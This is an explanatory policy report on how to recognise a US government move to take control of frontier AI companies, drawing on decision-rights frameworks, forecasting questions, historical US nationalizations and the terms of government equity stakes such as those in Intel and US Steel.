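# Signs that a government is moving to take control of frontier AI development

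## What counts as state control of AI development

State control of AI development means that a government, rather than a company, makes the final decisions about how the most capable AI systems are built and what happens to them afterwards. In the United States, companies still make those decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They pay for the computing, keep the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it) and choose when to release a product. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and sometimes threaten them. Anyone who wants to know whether such dealings lead to nationalization, or to a state program for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual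 work), first has to decide what would count as either one.

Until 2026, the question of nationalizing AI labs came up mostly among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Then the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defense, to make the company hand over an unrestricted version. Soon afterwards, Futurism quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he thought it "might be better if building AGI" were a government project. By June, the idea had drawn interest from both the left and the right. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan reported in *Automatic for the people?* that Senator Bernie Sanders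 wanted the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies, and that President Trump liked the idea of a "partnership with the American public".

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, with AI oversight high among their promises (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then, Sanders and two House members were pushing a bill under which a new federal department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that on November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the government authority to block training or releases, and that the companies' earlier appeals had produced no new law.

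Sanders, Amodei and the Pentagon have sought different things. Sanders's stakes would give the public profits and perhaps voting rights. Amodei's proposal would give the state a veto but no money, and the Pentagon wanted a product.

### The basic terms

Nationalization transfers ownership of a company, or final authority over it, from private hands to the state. National security is the usual reason given for nationalizing AI companies, but Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes it as a remedy for financial failure. It argues that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

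Soft nationalization means growing state control over companies that stay privately owned. The term is useful for describing a trend, but it is poorly suited to settling whether soft nationalization has begun, because no single act marks its start.

In a government-run AGI project, the state directs and pays for the training of frontier models, with or without company staff. Private companies can keep operating as before alongside such a project, so its existence alone does not show that the state controls the frontier. For the state to have that control, the project would have to overtake the companies, absorb them, or deprive them of the means to compete.

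Ordinary regulation, such as a duty to report safety tests, sets conditions for a whole class of firms and lets each firm decide what to do within them. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to obtain safety-test information from frontier developers. Fortune sensibly argues that forcing a company to produce something is closer to nationalization than forcing it to disclose something.

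In ordinary procurement, the government is a customer, and the company can turn the order down. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that in national security work the government is never just one buyer among others. That may well be true, so a practical test for any large contract is whether the company could refuse it and lose only the revenue. If it could, the contract is procurement, no matter how many classified systems run on the company's models.

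### Five questions about decision rights

The Cairo Review complains that the word "nationalization" can hide what is really in dispute, namely custody of the models, authority over release, access, and the ultimate right to decide. A decision right is the power to settle a given question. For a frontier developer five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who decides whether a training run starts, how large it is and when it stops?
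2. Who holds the weights, and who can stop the holder from copying or running them?
3. Who decides on release, whether to the public, to chosen customers or to the military?
4. Who directs the staff?
5. Who owns the returns?

Three simplified cases show how the answers can diverge.

| | A 5% non-voting government stake | A government laboratory run by a contractor | A private company whose releases need official consent |
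|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Company | State, through program and budget | Company |
| Weights | Company | State | Company |
| Release | Company | State | Company proposes, state may refuse |
| Staff | Company | Contractor, within the state's program | Company |
| Returns | Shareholders, 5% of them to the state | State, less the contractor's fee | Shareholders |

The stake will make headlines, but it only makes the state a part-owner and doesn't change who makes any of the decisions. At the contractor's laboratory, a private firm employs the staff and may operate under its own name, but the state makes all the important decisions. Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories work roughly this way, so an observer who looked only for the seizure of a company could miss a government AGI project.

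The consent case is the hardest to classify because the state can forbid a release but cannot order the company to train a model and cannot take the weights. A model can also be used without being released to the public. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and the National Security Agency reportedly used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, as The Cairo Review describes. A veto over public release would not have covered these uses unless the law defined release to include such arrangements.

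Full state control of AI development requires the power both to forbid work and to order it. A state that can only forbid work is a strict regulator, and one that can only order it is an overbearing customer. The permit bill would let officials forbid training, and the Pentagon's threat was an attempt to order a product.

The five questions are not equally important either. Training, weights and release matter most, because they determine which models exist, who can run them and who may use them. Returns matter least, because they determine only who gets rich. Staff fall in between, because formal rights are of little use without people who can train models. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing. Direction of the staff is therefore good evidence of how firmly a state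 holds the other rights, but a state can leave it to a contractor and still be in charge.

A government's stake in an AI company can be designed to carry more or less control than its size suggests. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two current proposals. One would distribute AI profits to citizens through publicly held non-voting shares, which would carry no control over the company's decisions even if they covered half of it. The other would give governments golden shares, which are small or nominal holdings with special rights, in this case a veto when public safety is at risk. One such share could be enough to stop a release. The state may not need shares at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government that gathers AGI development into one project under its direct control and monopolizes the necessary computing resources. Frontier training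 outside the project would then be impossible in practice, even though the government had not nationalized any company.

### One lever at a time, or one project

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, described one way the state could come to hold such rights. Private American companies lead the field, they argue, and advanced AI will strongly affect national security. The US government has prioritized military and technological superiority for decades, so they expect it to want more influence over these companies as their models improve. They argue that it will not need to buy or seize the companies to get that influence.

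Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. To control development, the government might first require reporting, then approval of large training runs, then licenses, and in an extreme case impose a ban. To influence management, it might start with advisers and end with seats on the board and a say in appointing executives. They expect officials to combine levers as events seem to demand, until regulation is hard to distinguish from nationalization. They see total nationalization as a last resort, partly because milder levers would usually be enough. Policymakers would also fear that removing private competition would endanger the American lead. The practical and legal obstacles are enormous too, since Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of the business.

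The argument about price is weaker than it looks because it counts against buying the companies, the part of nationalization that matters least for control. A president who wanted authority over training runs would not have to pay for Google's advertising business. The most severe versions of the levers (government-appointed executives, licensed training, a federal agency as sole distributor) would together amount to full state control without any change in ownership. Cheng and Katzke mainly predict how the state will gain control and what legal form that control will take. Their claim about how much control it will end up with is more modest, and rests on the third reason, that the state will stop pulling levers once its security concerns are met.

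The 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* extends the same idea to forms of control that are harder to observe. It also dismisses formal nationalization as clumsy. It imagines that officials turn up at the leading laboratories, say that nothing is official, ask to follow progress, and stay involved until the time comes to take explicit legal control. If that is right, the early steps leave few public traces, and a year without visible government action is only weak evidence that a government isn't moving to take control.

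Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects a single government project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include a version of this among four scenarios. In their US National Project scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They consider this unacceptably dangerous and do not forecast it. But they see no credible way for the current light-touch approach to remain stable, because governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance.

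Both camps expect more state involvement, but they disagree about whether partial control would satisfy a government that believed AGI was close. Shared authority is tolerable when a mistake would mean only a bad product launch, but much less so if officials think that one leaked set of weights, or one company's refusal, could decide a contest with China. On that view, partial control is a phase that ends abruptly. The Cairo Review takes a middle position, predicting that control will escalate in stages and that a takeover will become a serious option only after a crisis or after the milder stages fail.

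The events of 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's account. They include a threatened order, a voluntary channel for testing models before release, a temporary restriction on one Anthropic model and talk of government shares. But a government moving toward a single project would probably do all of these things first, so they also fit the early stages of the other account and are little help in deciding which forecast is right.

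### What a vague outcome allows

In July 2026, Kalash wrote in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization begins with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on procurement and export controls, and that by this definition "the nationalization of AI has already begun". The month before, The Cairo Review had judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", though soft nationalization was under way. The two largely agree on the facts but use different definitions, so someone who had predicted "nationalization by 2027" could claim success by citing Kalash, and someone who had predicted the opposite could do so by citing the Review. Headlines add to the confusion, as when Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies "nationalize" to government ownership stakes, which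 need not transfer any control.

Forecasts of nationalization depend heavily on how it is defined. On Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that users write, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates soft from hard nationalization by 2030. In September 2025 it stood at 78% for soft nationalization of any frontier company and 47% for hard. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting platform, put a question with the same two labels to its users, and in October 2025 their figures for OpenAI were 25% and 12%. The levels differ a good deal between the sites, and all of them predate the Pentagon dispute, so they are poor guides to the present. Still, on both sites the choice between soft and hard shifted the forecast about as much as major news would.

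Loose definitions of state control make forecasting questions hard to resolve. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* asks whether the government "assumes ownership or control" of a major laboratory and relies on credible news reports for the answer. This leaves unclear whether a 10% stake or a golden share would count. A longer definition can still be too broad. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* counts the power to override the company's leadership on core business decisions, development "or deployment". Because of that "or", the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 might arguably have counted, though hardly anyone would call it a seizure of the company. Even a percentage threshold can be ambiguous. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* sets one, but its creator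 admits to being unsure how to treat complex forms of ownership.

### The outcome to forecast

Full state control means that the state holds final decision rights over training, weights and release at the frontier. With a country, a date and a threshold, it becomes a statement that will turn out true or false:

> By December 31, 2030, the United States federal government will have had the final say over training, weights and release for at least 90 consecutive days, either at three or more of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (or their successors), or in a federal project whose models are the most capable in the country.

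"Final" means that the government can order as well as forbid, and that no executive, board or shareholder can overrule it. The period up to the date covers the rest of President Trump's term and nearly two years of his successor's. The list of four companies may become outdated, but naming them now prevents anyone from choosing the companies after the event. A takeover of Anthropic alone would be momentous but would not count, because the other three companies could still train what they liked. If the government then built its own project around Anthropic and overtook the others, that would count under the second half of the statement.

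The likely borderline cases need rules in advance:

- Ownership does not count by itself, whatever the percentage. Votes count only if they let the government settle all three matters.
- Permits, mandatory tests and release vetoes do not count by themselves, because they only forbid.
- A contract does not count while the company remains free to refuse it. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* has a similar exclusion for relationships like those with military contractors.
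- A contractor-run laboratory does count if the government holds the three rights, whoever employs the staff.
- Days on which a court has suspended the government's authority do not count toward the 90.
- The evidence must be a published law, order, contract, court record or official statement, or reports by three news organizations with sources of their own. The same standard applies to the claim that a government project leads the country.
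- If the matter is still unclear 30 days after the deadline, the answer is no, which is the rule that Manifold uses.

Under these strict rules, a United States in which a federal department licensed every large training run would score as a "no", although many reasonable people would call that state control. A second record, kept beside the yes-or-no answer, would capture such cases. For each company and each of the three rights, it would list one of three entries, "company decides", "state can forbid" or "state can also order". A change from "company decides" to "state can forbid" would then be visible without anyone having to call it nationalization. A takeover that stayed secret past the deadline would also score as a "no", and no wording that depends on public evidence can avoid that.

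The same statement can be used for another country by changing the names of the country and its companies, but each country needs its own answer. China's government can already steer its developers through licensing, procurement and party channels, so its ordinary dealings with them would exceed an American threshold for unusual pressure.

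## What came before past government takeovers

A forecast of a takeover should start with how often governments have taken over private industries and how much warning the public had. The US government has done this fairly often. In *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, Hanna lists dozens of seized companies and several whole industries. He favors public ownership and counts any clear shift in ownership or control, so his list is longer than one limited to full state control would be. Some of the seizures he lists lasted less than three weeks.

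### Railroads and wires in the First World War

In August 1916, more than seven months before the country was at war, Congress gave President Woodrow Wilson the power to take the railroads. A clause in an army funding act, which Wilson (1917) quoted in his takeover proclamation, let the president take possession of any transportation system "in time of war". After the country entered the war in April 1917, railroad executives began to coordinate their lines voluntarily, partly to avoid a takeover, according to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*. In December the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, told Congress that voluntary steps could never do enough. The commission said the government could either suspend most antitrust law so that the railroads could run as one organization, or take possession of them (Financial History, 2024). Wilson signed the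 proclamation on December 26, and it took effect two days later.

The railroads' problems had been public for most of 1917. Financial History reports that more than 145,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at eastern terminals that February, and according to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*, nearly one-fifth of the railroad companies were bankrupt that year. Hanna adds that a strike was looming and that some companies had refused to cooperate with the wartime coordinating board.

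The railroads' owners did well financially under federal control. Wilson promised them yearly payments equal to their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, and let them keep paying regular dividends. Directors and officers stayed in their posts, but a federal director general could overrule them on anything. Congress confirmed the arrangement in March 1918, and the government returned the railroads to private management in March 1920, sixteen months after the armistice, according to *Railroad Administration, US*.

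Wilson gained comparable power over the telephone and telegraph only two weeks before he used it, although people had been discussing a takeover for years. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) cites a newspaper report from October 1913 that the administration was quietly preparing to nationalize both. That December, Postmaster General Albert Burleson argued for public ownership in his annual report. Congress held hearings in 1915 but took no action. A few years before the hearings, AT&T had told its shareholders that the subject was unlikely to become "anything more than academic, at least for the present", a prediction that held for six years.

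Telegraph operators called a strike for April 1918, postponed it, and called another for July 8. Representative James Aswell, whose bill for permanent government operation had died in committee that winter, sponsored a version limited to the war, which was introduced on June 27 and passed the House 222 to 4. Wilson had promised to use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union called off its July strike at the labor secretary's request, but Wilson still signed the measure on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later.

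AT&T's terms were generous too. According to Janson and Yoo, the government guaranteed the company's dividend of eight dollars a share, covered its taxes and soon handed daily operations to a board of industry executives. Leasing the network also spared the government the cost of buying it. A Wilson-era document, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion and described the cost of purchase as the main obstacle to keeping it permanently. Private control resumed at the end of July 1919.

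Radio companies had the least warning. President Wilson took over the industry under a 1912 law on the day the United States entered the First World War. The Navy later refused to return some of the assets to American Marconi, which it regarded as British-controlled, and arranged for them to go to a new American company, RCA.

### Seizing a company that refuses

In the Second World War, labor disputes prompted most seizures. The National War Labor Board settled disputes between companies and unions, and President Franklin Roosevelt sometimes seized plants when a company or union defied it. At first he relied on general wartime powers, which he used to seize about 3,300 coal mines in 1943. That June, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which authorized him to seize any facility that could be used for war production.

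Sewell Avery, chairman of the retail chain Montgomery Ward, refused to follow the National War Labor Board's orders on union contracts. In April 1944 Roosevelt had the Commerce Department seize the company's main Chicago facility, and soldiers removed Avery from his office. The government soon gave the facility back after a union election. Avery kept defying the board, so in December the government seized Ward properties in several states and held them into 1945, though shareholders owned the company throughout. The company contested the seizure in court and lost on appeal.

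Other seizures came faster. Philadelphia's transit workers struck on August 1, 1944, against the promotion of Black employees, and Roosevelt signed a seizure order on August 3. The government returned the system two weeks later. Neither this seizure nor the 19-day railroad seizure of the previous winter lasted long enough to meet the 90-day test for full state control.

Companies that resisted could also expect worse terms. The War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918 during a dispute over fired union members, and the company received 30% of the compensation it claimed, according to Hanna. The government guaranteed the incomes of the railroads and AT&T, which had cooperated. A company that expects a takeover therefore has some reason to welcome it, so friendly relations with the government are weak evidence that no takeover is coming.

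### Airport screening and mortgage finance

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, private firms screened passengers at American airports. Hanna describes low pay, very high staff turnover and frequent regulatory violations, none of which had led to a federal takeover. After the attacks, both parties wanted a larger federal role. Democrats and some moderate Republicans wanted federal employees to do the screening, while more conservative Republicans wanted private firms under stricter oversight. President George W. Bush signed the law creating a federal screening agency on November 19. The agency hired about 60,000 people in its first year, and federal control has continued since. The government did not take over the screening firms themselves, but they lost the screening business. One of them, Huntleigh, sued for compensation and lost in a federal appeals court in 2008.

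Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that Congress set up to buy mortgages, and by 2008 they owned or guaranteed about 40% of U.S. mortgages. On July 13, as their shares collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for power to lend to them and invest in them without a fixed limit. He argued that a large enough power would calm investors and might never have to be used. Congress granted it and created a stronger regulator in a law that President Bush signed on July 30. On September 6 the regulator put both companies into conservatorship, meaning it ran them in place of their boards and shareholders. The government received the right to buy about 80% of their common stock, later took their profits, and still controlled them more than a decade later.

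Like Wilson, Paulson presented a new power as a precaution, and in both cases the administration used the power within weeks. Officials may mean such assurances when they give them, but observers should still treat the new power as the more important sign.

### How much warning there was

The table gives two intervals for each case, one from an early public sign and one from the law that supplied the power.

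| Takeover | Early public sign | From sign to control | From law to control | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, April 1917 | Bill for Navy control, December 1916 | Under 4 months | 4 years 8 months | Partly; some assets went to RCA |
| Railroads, December 1917 | Freight congestion, February 1917 | About 10 months | 16 months | March 1920 |
| Telephone and telegraph, July 1918 | Press report, October 1913 | 4 years 10 months | 15 days | July 1919 |
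| Same takeover, later sign | Strike call for April 1918 | Under 4 months | 15 days | July 1919 |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Plant seizure law, June 1943 | About 10 months | About 10 months | Soon; seized again, returned 1945 |
| Philadelphia transit, August 1944 | Strike, August 1 | 2 days | About 14 months | August 17, 1944 |
| Airport screening, November 2001 | Attacks of September 11 | 10 weeks | None: the law ordered the takeover | No |
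| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | Request for powers, July 13 | 8 weeks | Just over 5 weeks | No |

The first interval depends heavily on what counts as a sign. The telephone takeover had either almost five years of warning or less than four months. The longer figure is counted from a sign that would have misled people for most of that time. The ten months for Montgomery Ward are counted from a law that applied to thousands of companies without naming any.

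The second interval is more useful because it separates two situations. When Congress had to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis, the government took control immediately or within about five weeks of the law's signing. When a suitable law already existed, its date did not help predict when a takeover would come. President Harry Truman's August 1950 order seizing the railroads, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1950), cites the same 1916 act that Wilson had used 33 years earlier. Someone waiting for Congress to act would have had no warning of that seizure, and would have had two days to notice the trouble in Philadelphia.

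Most takeovers also happened in wartime, however they are counted. Between the Korean War and 2009, Hanna records about six takeovers that covered all or much of an industry: passenger railroads, northeastern freight railroads, failed savings and loans, airport screening, mortgage finance and automakers. That is roughly one per decade across the whole economy, and far fewer for any single industry. None of the six involved profitable companies that were doing what the government wanted. The airport screening companies had failed at their task, and the companies in the other cases were insolvent, close to it, or eager to get rid of a loss-making service.

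### The program nobody could see

The atomic bomb program is the precedent people most often suggest for a government AGI project, but it is a poor guide to warning signs because ordinary observers had almost nothing to record while it was secret. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 to build the bomb, and the public first heard of it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

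The Manhattan Project also had hardly any private industry to take over. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) classes it as a new government enterprise rather than the takeover of an existing company. Firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran plants under contract, but no company was already selling enriched uranium, so no shareholders or customers stood to lose from government control. The government gained legal control of the field afterwards, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, following most of a year of public debate in Congress. The act made the government the owner of fissionable material and of nearly all facilities that produced it, and provided compensation for anyone who already held such material. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors.

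The secrecy depended on money that few people could trace. The program first drew on the president's discretionary funds. Later the War Department placed the program's costs in Army appropriations under general headings such as "expediting production". In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders what the money was for, and they helped pass the funding without explaining it to their colleagues. Senate leaders learned of it a few months later. Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into war spending, had asked about one of the plants in 1943 but dropped the matter when Stimson asked him to. Newspapers agreed to avoid the subject at the censorship office's request.

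One sign was still visible to outsiders. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that the work had become secret. A halt in publishing is easier to miss or explain away than an announcement.

A program the size of the Manhattan Project would be harder to hide now. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts the project's cost at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, or about $80 billion a year in the 2020 US economy. Federal spending was around 40% of GDP during the war, so the project took about 1% of federal spending. In 2020, $80 billion was more than a tenth of the defense budget. The paper also argues that AI research is open enough that a secret national AGI project would at least have set off persistent rumors.

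That argument is less reassuring if private companies have already paid for the computers. A government could then direct the work through a classified agreement while adding little money of its own, so the budget would show little sign of the project. Levin and Maas mention clandestine support for private companies as one form such a project could take. The absence of a published appropriation should therefore lower a tracker's estimated probability of a secret project only modestly, and by less if researchers have also become less public about their work.

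### The same signs without a takeover

The Apollo program cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, the same share as the bomb program, and it was public from the start. The government set the goal, paid for the work and ran the missions. It bought most of the hardware from private aerospace companies, which stayed private. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program of 2020, also combined a national emergency, an urgent deadline and billions of dollars in public money. Officials from the health and defense departments ran it together and used the Defense Production Act to get priority for supplies, but the drug companies kept their vaccines and patents.

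Hanna describes other cases. Congress guaranteed loans to the defense contractor Lockheed in 1971 and to Chrysler in 1980. Chrysler's rescue came with federal oversight, including approval of asset sales above $5 million, but the company bought back the government's stock warrants in 1983. After September 11, airlines received $5 billion in direct aid and were offered up to $10 billion in loans and guarantees. In the financial crisis, 707 banks took federal capital, mostly in exchange for nonvoting shares.

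In two other cases, by contrast, the government provided financial support before taking control. In 1984 federal regulators arranged emergency support for the bank Continental Illinois, and when that failed they took 80% of it and replaced its managers. The Bush administration lent General Motors $13.4 billion in December 2008. The Obama administration forced out GM's chairman in March 2009, and by summer the government owned 60.8% of a new company that held GM's main assets.

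Public money led to government control in two of the eight episodes, a false-alarm rate of 75%. The rate is close to 100% if each company is counted separately, because of the 707 banks. The episode count is a better starting point for AI because those banks were all responding to one program, but it gives only a rough estimate, since there are just eight cases and they were chosen partly because they are well known.

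Two other signs can be counted in the same rough way:

| Sign | Control followed | No such control followed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for a company or industry the government considers vital | 2 episodes | 6 episodes | 75% |
| Proposal in Congress for government to own or run the wires, radio or railroads, 1913–1919 | 3 within a year | 4 | 57% |
| Plant close to seizure in the last three months of the Second World War | About 13 | About 20 | About 60% |

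Government control followed three of the seven proposals: the radio bill of December 1916 and Aswell's two wire proposals in 1918. Two of those three died in committee, and the government acted under a different law. The other four proposals had no result. They came in peacetime, or after the armistice, when the government wanted to make its wartime control permanent. If a war is near, a bill's failure is therefore weak evidence that the government won't take control.

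The last row comes from Hanna's quotation of John Ohly, who wrote a government study of the wartime seizures. The government was taking about one plant a week, and in "a score of other situations" it stopped at the last minute or the war ended first. Even a company on the brink of seizure was more likely than not to escape. A few of those 20 companies might have lost their plants if the war had lasted longer, so the 60% figure is probably a little high.

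Laws that permit a takeover look like a far more reliable sign, since presidents used the powers that Congress granted in 1912, 1916, 1918, 1943 and 2008. But historians find these laws by working backwards from takeovers, so they miss the powers that nobody used. Some laws of this kind certainly didn't lead to a takeover, but we can't tell from Hanna's cases what share.

### What separates the two groups

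Nearly every takeover happened during a war or financial collapse, but most of the false alarms also happened during crises. The most useful comparison is between companies in the same crisis. After September 11, the government gave money to the airlines, which were short of it, but Congress replaced the airport screening firms, which had failed at their job. In 2008, the government gave most banks the capital they needed but took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were near collapse and too large to let fail.

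Hanna observes that governments have often nationalized companies that were blocking the response to a crisis, whether through obstruction, incompetence or incapacity. The false alarms are consistent with this. Aerospace and drug companies were willing and able to deliver what the government wanted, so it could pay them and leave them alone. Chrysler recovered after its loan guarantees, whereas Continental Illinois and GM kept failing after their first round of help. Lockheed is an exception, because it stayed private even though the Defense Department had already bailed it out once before 1971. By itself, then, a subsidy to a frontier developer is weak evidence of a coming takeover. A second rescue after the first has failed would be stronger evidence, though not conclusive, as Lockheed shows.

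A company's refusal matters only if the government has a legal way to override it, which Truman lacked in 1952 when the Supreme Court undid his seizure of the steel mills. A refusal also matters less if the government can use another supplier. It had no alternative to the railroads it took over in 1917, or to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, other frontier developers were available. TBPN Digest recounts that the Pentagon threatened compulsion but then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which is a way to get rid of a supplier. The same refusal would be a much stronger sign of a takeover if only Anthropic had a model the military believed it needed.

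## How to read a government equity stake

Between January 2025 and late October 2026, the Trump administration announced 43 deals that gave the US government shares in a company or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that the deals totaled about $30 billion. Because the administration announced roughly two deals a month, a new stake is weak evidence that the government wants to run the company, and the terms of the deal are much better evidence.

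### What a stake can carry

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on dividends and a vote on matters put to shareholders, mainly the election of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, so a shareholder who can elect most of the directors controls the company. A shareholder with only one of seven board seats can read the board's papers and argue for a decision, but can be outvoted.

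Contracts and company charters can add other rights. Information rights let a holder see what other shareholders can't, which at a frontier developer might include training plans or safety test results. Vetoes, which lawyers usually call consent rights, require the company to get the holder's permission before taking certain actions. Conversion rights let a holder exchange one kind of claim for another, such as a loan or a non-voting share for a voting share.

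The parties can combine these rights however they like, so it helps to read a stake in a fixed order:

1. Size. The percentage sets the state's portion of any dividends. It affects control only if the shares vote.
2. Class of share. Some shares carry many votes and others none, so 5% of the equity can mean far more or far less than 5% of the votes.
3. Special rights. These include board seats, information, vetoes and conversion, along with the events that trigger them.
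4. The holder. A public investment fund cares mostly about returns, while the Pentagon would care about access to models.
5. Conditions on sale. A government that plans to sell on the open market is acting as an investor.

The special rights attached to a government's stake matter most for control. News reports usually lead with the size of the stake, and the document that contains the rights often appears days later.

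### Intel and US Steel

The US government's deal with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 was large but gave the government little control. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, the government agreed to pay Intel about $8.87 billion, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million common shares to the Commerce Department, or about 9.9% of the company. About $5.7 billion of the money was already due to Intel under a grant agreement, and the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, an existing program for making chips for the military.

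The government's shares in Intel carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said days before the deal that they would not (Fortune, 2025). The department must vote them as Intel's board recommends unless a proposal would breach the agreement, keep Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or seriously harm the company's relationship with the government. In its press release, Intel (2025) described the holding as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or information rights.

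Intel also issued the government warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government can't forbid Intel to sell the foundry, but a sale would let the government buy roughly another 5% of Intel, possibly at a steep discount, and the other shareholders would bear the cost. The department had to keep its securities for a year and may now sell them only in offerings spread among many buyers, so it can't sell the whole stake to a favored company.

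At US Steel, by contrast, the US government can block some decisions but may own no equity. Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company outright in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. The government received a golden share, which a lawyer quoted by S&P Global did not expect to involve any equity. Newsio (2025) reported that Nippon Steel needs the government's written consent for decisions about the future of the Granite City steelworks in Illinois through 2027, cuts to base pay through 2030, delays to $10.8 billion of investment, and purchases of competing American businesses.

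According to Spotlight PA (2025), U.S. Steel's charter requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. Trump reportedly used this power about three months after the purchase closed to stop a planned shutdown at Granite City (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). That November, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, Trump (2025) wrote that the company's continued operation was a matter of national security, handed the consent powers to an under secretary of commerce, and appointed a director.

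| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Up to 433.3 million common shares, about 9.9% | Class G preferred stock, the golden share |
| Votes | With the board, apart from the exceptions | Elects one director |
| Vetoes | None | Granite City, pay, investment, some acquisitions |
| Who acts for the government | Commerce Department | Trump or his designee; later Treasury and Commerce |

The golden share is the smaller holding, but it gives the government more control because it covers particular decisions. The larger holding consists of votes that the government has mostly promised to cast with management. The golden share's bans can also work as orders, since forbidding a company to close a plant in effect requires it to keep the plant running, and forbidding it to delay an investment requires it to spend the money.

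A golden share in a frontier developer could work the same way. A veto over releases would only let the state block them, but if the company needed the state's consent to reduce the computing set aside for government work, the state could in effect order that work to continue. Neither clause would let officials start a training run that the company had not planned, so even a strong golden share would probably fall short of full state control unless it protected a very long list of commitments.

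A golden share does not show which way a government is moving, either. The term dates from Britain in the 1980s, when the Thatcher government wanted to keep some say over companies it was selling, as Fortune (2025) explains. In China, by contrast, state bodies have extended the state's reach by holding comparable "special management shares" in some technology companies.

A government's influence over a company can go beyond the contract terms of its stake. Intel warned investors that the state's ownership, together with its power over laws and regulations, might limit the deals the company could make. But most of that influence doesn't depend on owning shares. For example, Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI delayed the full launch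 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### The talk of stakes in AI companies

According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pressing the administration for about a year to consider a public stake before Trump took up the idea. On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When a reporter asked whether the public might receive dividends, he said he was considering it (NOTUS, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*).

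Trump also promised a meeting with a dozen or more executives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reported that nobody had scheduled one and that some companies knew nothing of the talks he described. Several of its sources thought Altman had suggested the equity idea to protect OpenAI, and one said it's hard for a company to fail when the government is attached to it.

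Sanders wanted the government to take 50% stakes in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock, and to get seats on their boards. People in the industry were talking about much smaller stakes, of 1% to 5%.

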